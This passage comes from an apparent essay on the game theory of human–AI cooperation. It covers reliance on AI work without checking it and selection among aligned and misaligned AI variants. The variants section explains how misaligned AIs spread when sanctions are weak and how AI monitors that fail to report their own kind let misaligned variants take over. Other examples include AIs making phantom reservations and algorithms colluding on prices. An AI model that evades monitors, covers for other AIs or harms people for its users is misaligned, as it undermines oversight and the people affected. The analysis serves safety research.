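Discriminatory AIs change the payoffs. Someone who helps has a chance α of meeting an AI that helps in return, so helping earns 2α − 1 more than not helping. Helping spreads if these AIs make up more than half the population and dies out if they make up less. The strength of selection, β, affects only how fast this happens. In this example, if β is below about 0.69, fewer Samaritans than discriminatory AIs are needed to get everyone to help. This agrees with Zimmaro and colleagues' general finding that Samaritans do better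 in slow-moving societies and discriminatory AIs in fast-moving ones. If the help were worth 5, discriminatory AIs would need to make up only 20 percent of the population, and Samaritans would have the advantage only when β was below about 0.22.

A discriminatory AI also has to predict who will help. If it misjudged 10 percent of people, the share needed in the first example would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent.

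The cooperation that Samaritans produce isn't a Nash equilibrium, because anyone could gain 1 by no longer helping. It lasts only because people copy the AIs. If they never did, people would stop helping however many Samaritans there were. Zimmaro and colleagues find that when people can tell AIs from humans, cooperation increases if people disregard how well the AIs do. If a person who looks at a Samaritan copies it half the time, whatever it earns, the share of Samaritans needed for everyone to help falls from 63 to 48 percent at β = 1, and from 99 to 66 percent at β = 5.

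### Do people cooperate with machines?

Experiments give some reason to doubt that people would follow a Samaritan's example. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which found that people act more selfishly when some players are artificial and try to exploit the artificial ones. It also describes an experiment in which groups of six had to avoid a shared loss. The mixed groups included three AI agents of a kind that had succeeded at this before. They did no better than all-human groups, but the people in them earned more on average, presumably because they left more of the burden to the AI agents.

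*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each played a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game once, for money, with either a person or an AI agent. Americans cooperated less with the AI than with people, a pattern the same researchers had earlier named algorithm exploitation. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. The American result therefore can't be a fixed human response to machines, and customs in other countries might also change it.

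People's willingness to cooperate with an AI also depends on how it behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with agents based on large language models. The players could talk before they played, and researchers gave each agent a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. Like human players, they sometimes broke promises to cooperate, but they still established cooperation as the norm.

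This counts against the Samaritan design if the aim is to get people to treat the AI well. But the Samaritan model requires that people who meet a helpful AI go on to help others, which none of these experiments measures. The stakes were also small and the machines harmless. People who exploit a program that can't retaliate might be more careful with a superintelligence that could.

### Getting locked into unchecked reliance

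People can also fall into the habit of using an AI's work without checking it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes how this habit might become dominant in a population. The AI in the paper resembles today's chatbots. Its answers can sound right when they are wrong, though it doesn't scheme against its users. Its developer may gain more from making it seem trustworthy than from making it easy to check.

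Hila distinguishes five strategies, from the most reflective to the least:

- Reflective augmentation: the user looks for objections to the AI's output and accepts a conclusion only after working through the reasons for it.
- Collaborative synthesis: the user sets goals and limits, and the user and the AI refine drafts in turn.
- Supervisory verification: the AI produces a draft, and the user audits it before using it.
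- Selective offloading: the user checks work when a mistake would matter and delegates the rest.
- Instrumental delegation: the user accepts the output unless an error is obvious.

Users switch between these strategies as their trust changes, as they notice errors, and as checking seems more or less of a burden. Users who mainly want to produce a lot are likely to end up delegating. Fluent answers keep their trust high, and because they rarely check, they find few errors that might lower it. Users who care more about accuracy or understanding tend to settle on a mixture of checking and delegating.

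A choice that is convenient for each user can leave all of them worse off. Suppose 100 people rely on one another's work. Checking a piece of work takes time worth 4 units and benefits each of the 100, including the checker, by 0.1 units. If everyone checks one piece, each gets 100 × 0.1 − 4 = 6, and if no one does, each gets 0. But anyone who stops checking saves 4 and loses only 0.1. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which delegating is the dominant strategy.

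To explain why people stay in the worse outcome, Hila adapts the economist Brian Arthur's theory of how inferior technologies become entrenched. A person's payoff from delegating is

(quality of the results ÷ effort) + r × (number of people who delegate),

where r measures the benefit of working the same way as others. In Arthur's theory, wider adoption makes a technology more attractive. Here, quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the skill to catch them.

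For example, let n be the fraction of the population that delegates, and let r be 4. Delegating takes 1 unit of effort, and the quality of its results falls from 10 to 4 as n rises from 0 to 1. Checking takes 2 units of effort and always gives results of quality 10, and people who check benefit in the same way from others who check. Delegating is then worth 10 − 2n, and checking is worth 9 − 4n.

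| Share who delegate | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from checking |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 9 |
| half | 9 | 7 |
| all | 8 | 5 |

Everyone starts with 9, has a reason to switch, and ends up with 8. Someone who then went back to checking would get 5.

Hila thinks institutions could prevent this with audits, penalties and rules on disclosing AI use. The example suggests institutions should act early. While everyone still checks, a penalty of slightly more than 1 for unchecked work is enough to keep them checking. Once everyone delegates, the penalty must exceed 3 to get them checking again. A penalty of 2 would turn the situation into an assurance game, in which checking survives only if at least half the population already does it.

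Hila considers three collective outcomes plausible, one of which is delegation lock-in. In the best outcome, institutions set standards that make careful use worthwhile. In the third, which Hila calls stratified assurance, a lasting minority of careful users prevents full lock-in. With the payoffs in the table, this minority would shrink because the disadvantage of checking grows from 1 to 3 as others stop checking. Careful users would persist if reliable work became more valuable as it became rarer, as in the chicken game, or if they valued understanding for its own sake. Hila also expects open discussion to encourage responsible norms, whereas seeing only how much others produce encourages delegation.

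The framework comes without data or simulations, but its assumption that people lose skills has support from other research. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual GPS users formed weaker mental maps than people who navigated unaided. Pilots who rely on autopilot can also lose flying skills. If people's ability to judge an AI's proposals declined in the same way, they would make errors more often in the off-switch game, and even an AI that served them would have less reason to defer to them.

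### Selection among AI variants

People who stop checking also make it easier for misaligned AIs to spread. In Mohseni's main model the AI is a single party, but he also considers a population of variants, at any level of capability, that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share a and keeps 1 − a. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants spread when

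σq < a,

that is, when the expected sanction is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to people.

Suppose each variant has resources of 1, aligned variants leave 0.2 to people, misaligned variants leave nothing, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones. If each caught variant loses 30 percent of its resources, the expected sanction is 0.15, so misaligned variants keep 0.85 on average. Aligned variants keep 0.8, so the misaligned ones spread. If each caught variant loses 50 percent instead, misaligned variants keep only 0.75 on average and die out. With the smaller sanction, they grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 92 periods under the replicator dynamic, compared with about 23 periods with no sanction.

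More generous AIs need more protection, since an AI that leaves people half of all resources is stable only if its rivals can expect to lose half of theirs. Economic growth helps because it reduces the share people need to reach their pre-AI baseline. The expected sanction has to be at least a third if AI has tripled human productivity, but only a tenth if AI has raised it tenfold. But detection may get worse at the same time. If a misaligned variant loses half its resources when caught, and the chance of catching it falls from 80 to 30 percent, the expected sanction falls from 0.4 to 0.15.

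People might not be able to follow what the variants are doing, so they may want AIs to do the monitoring. Suppose the monitors come from the same AI population and only the aligned monitors report what they find. The chance of detection then falls in proportion to the share of misaligned variants, z. If the expected sanction is 0.4 when misaligned variants are very rare, it is 0.4(1 − z) at share z.

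| Misaligned share of the AI population | Expected sanction | Misaligned variants keep | Aligned variants keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 25 percent | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50 percent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75 percent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The tipping point is at 1 − 0.2/0.4, or half the population. Misaligned variants die out below it and take over above it. A population that had resisted a few misaligned variants for years could still be taken over if one faulty update misaligned most of its members at once. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. Human monitors would meet this condition only if they did the checking themselves. If they delegated it to the AIs, as Hila fears, the tipping point would return.

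The result depends on assuming that a variant spreads faster when it keeps more resources. Today, developers decide which systems to copy or retire, a process closer to animal breeding than to natural selection. Losing customers also counts as a sanction. If a misaligned variant lost a quarter of its business, it would keep 0.75 in the first example and die out without any formal monitoring. This protection weakens if AIs come to do most of their business with one another.

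One well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect people if other AIs cared less about them. When several AIs care about people to some degree, each benefits when another provides for people, so the most caring AI gives first and the others give only after it has given all it has. Suppose two AIs each control 50 units of output. If the more caring one gives people 30 and the other gives nothing, the first has 20 left to invest and the second has 50, so the less caring AI grows faster. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources isn't aligned enough, people's share eventually falls to their pre-AI baseline or below.

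### Does training an AI alone make it uncooperative?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the usual way of building AIs is already a problem. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, tune it against a fixed measure of quality and score it on fixed tests. None of these responds strategically to the AI, but people, institutions and other AIs do. An AI built this way can therefore do exactly what its designers asked and still make things worse. In their example, several restaurant-booking AIs make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty.

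An AI's strategy can be self-undermining when others respond to it. Suppose an AI makes phantom restaurant reservations and restaurants respond by overbooking. Each additional reservation would gain the AI's users 10 if restaurants didn't respond, and each additional unit of overbooking loses them 5. A reservation that causes one unit of overbooking still brings a net gain of 5, but one that causes three brings a net loss of 5. An AI that had learned only from historical data, which still show a gain of 10, would keep making reservations even in the second case.

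The mathematical version of this argument requires that people respond strongly to the AI's behavior and that their responses harm it. The second condition often fails. For example, an AI that learns that drivers keep to the right will do the same, which gives everyone else more reason to keep right. Because following a convention reinforces it, an AI that treats the world as fixed could do well wherever people mainly want to coordinate. The argument is strongest where one side's gain provokes resistance from the other.

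A superintelligence might also learn to predict how people will respond. Trivedi and colleagues reply that past data can't cover a situation that the AI itself creates, and that people change their behaviour when they know about a prediction. But some predictions remain true after people hear them. Suppose an AI announces what fraction of workers will join a strike, and when it announces y, the fraction who join is 0.9 − 0.5y. A forecast of 80 percent leads to a turnout of 50 percent, but a forecast of 60 percent comes true. The AI would still have to know how people respond to forecasts, so the objection about new situations is the stronger one. Trivedi and colleagues add that even perfect prediction wouldn't make a decision legitimate, because people want to be able to challenge decisions that affect them. This is a good reason not to let an AI decide alone, but it doesn't show that the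 AI would be unable to cooperate.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Playing repeated games with large language models* finds that they do relatively well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where self-interest favours defection, and relatively poorly in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* describes agents in a ring who either give up some of their own payoff to help all their neighbours or help none. Keeping the same neighbours can sustain cooperation among people, but it didn't among these agents. Both results fit the argument. The fair agents that matched human partners count against it, because they were also language models, and changing their persona alone made them better or worse partners. Fixed strategies can also bring out cooperation,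 as the generous programs in the extortion experiment did, although their designers had considered how a partner would respond.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "cooperative". Trivedi and colleagues point to pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. In the ordinary sense, those algorithms cooperated with one another at their customers' expense. But Trivedi and colleagues use the word for a society's selection of good equilibria. By that standard, no training method alone could make an AI cooperative, because the equilibrium a society reaches also depends on everyone else in it.

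They also reject the idea that competition will favour cooperative AIs without deliberate design. Selection favours cooperation when partners can recognise one another, meet again and punish defectors, but a developer can retrain an AI or deploy it under another name. Changing the payoffs may be more promising. According to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, mechanisms that align individual and group incentives through payoffs should work however the agents learn. Mohseni's sanctions are an example, because a misaligned variant loses the same resources whether it learned alone or among others. Keeping the payoffs right as behaviour changes is difficult, since developers can update an AI in days while laws and institutions may take years to catch up.
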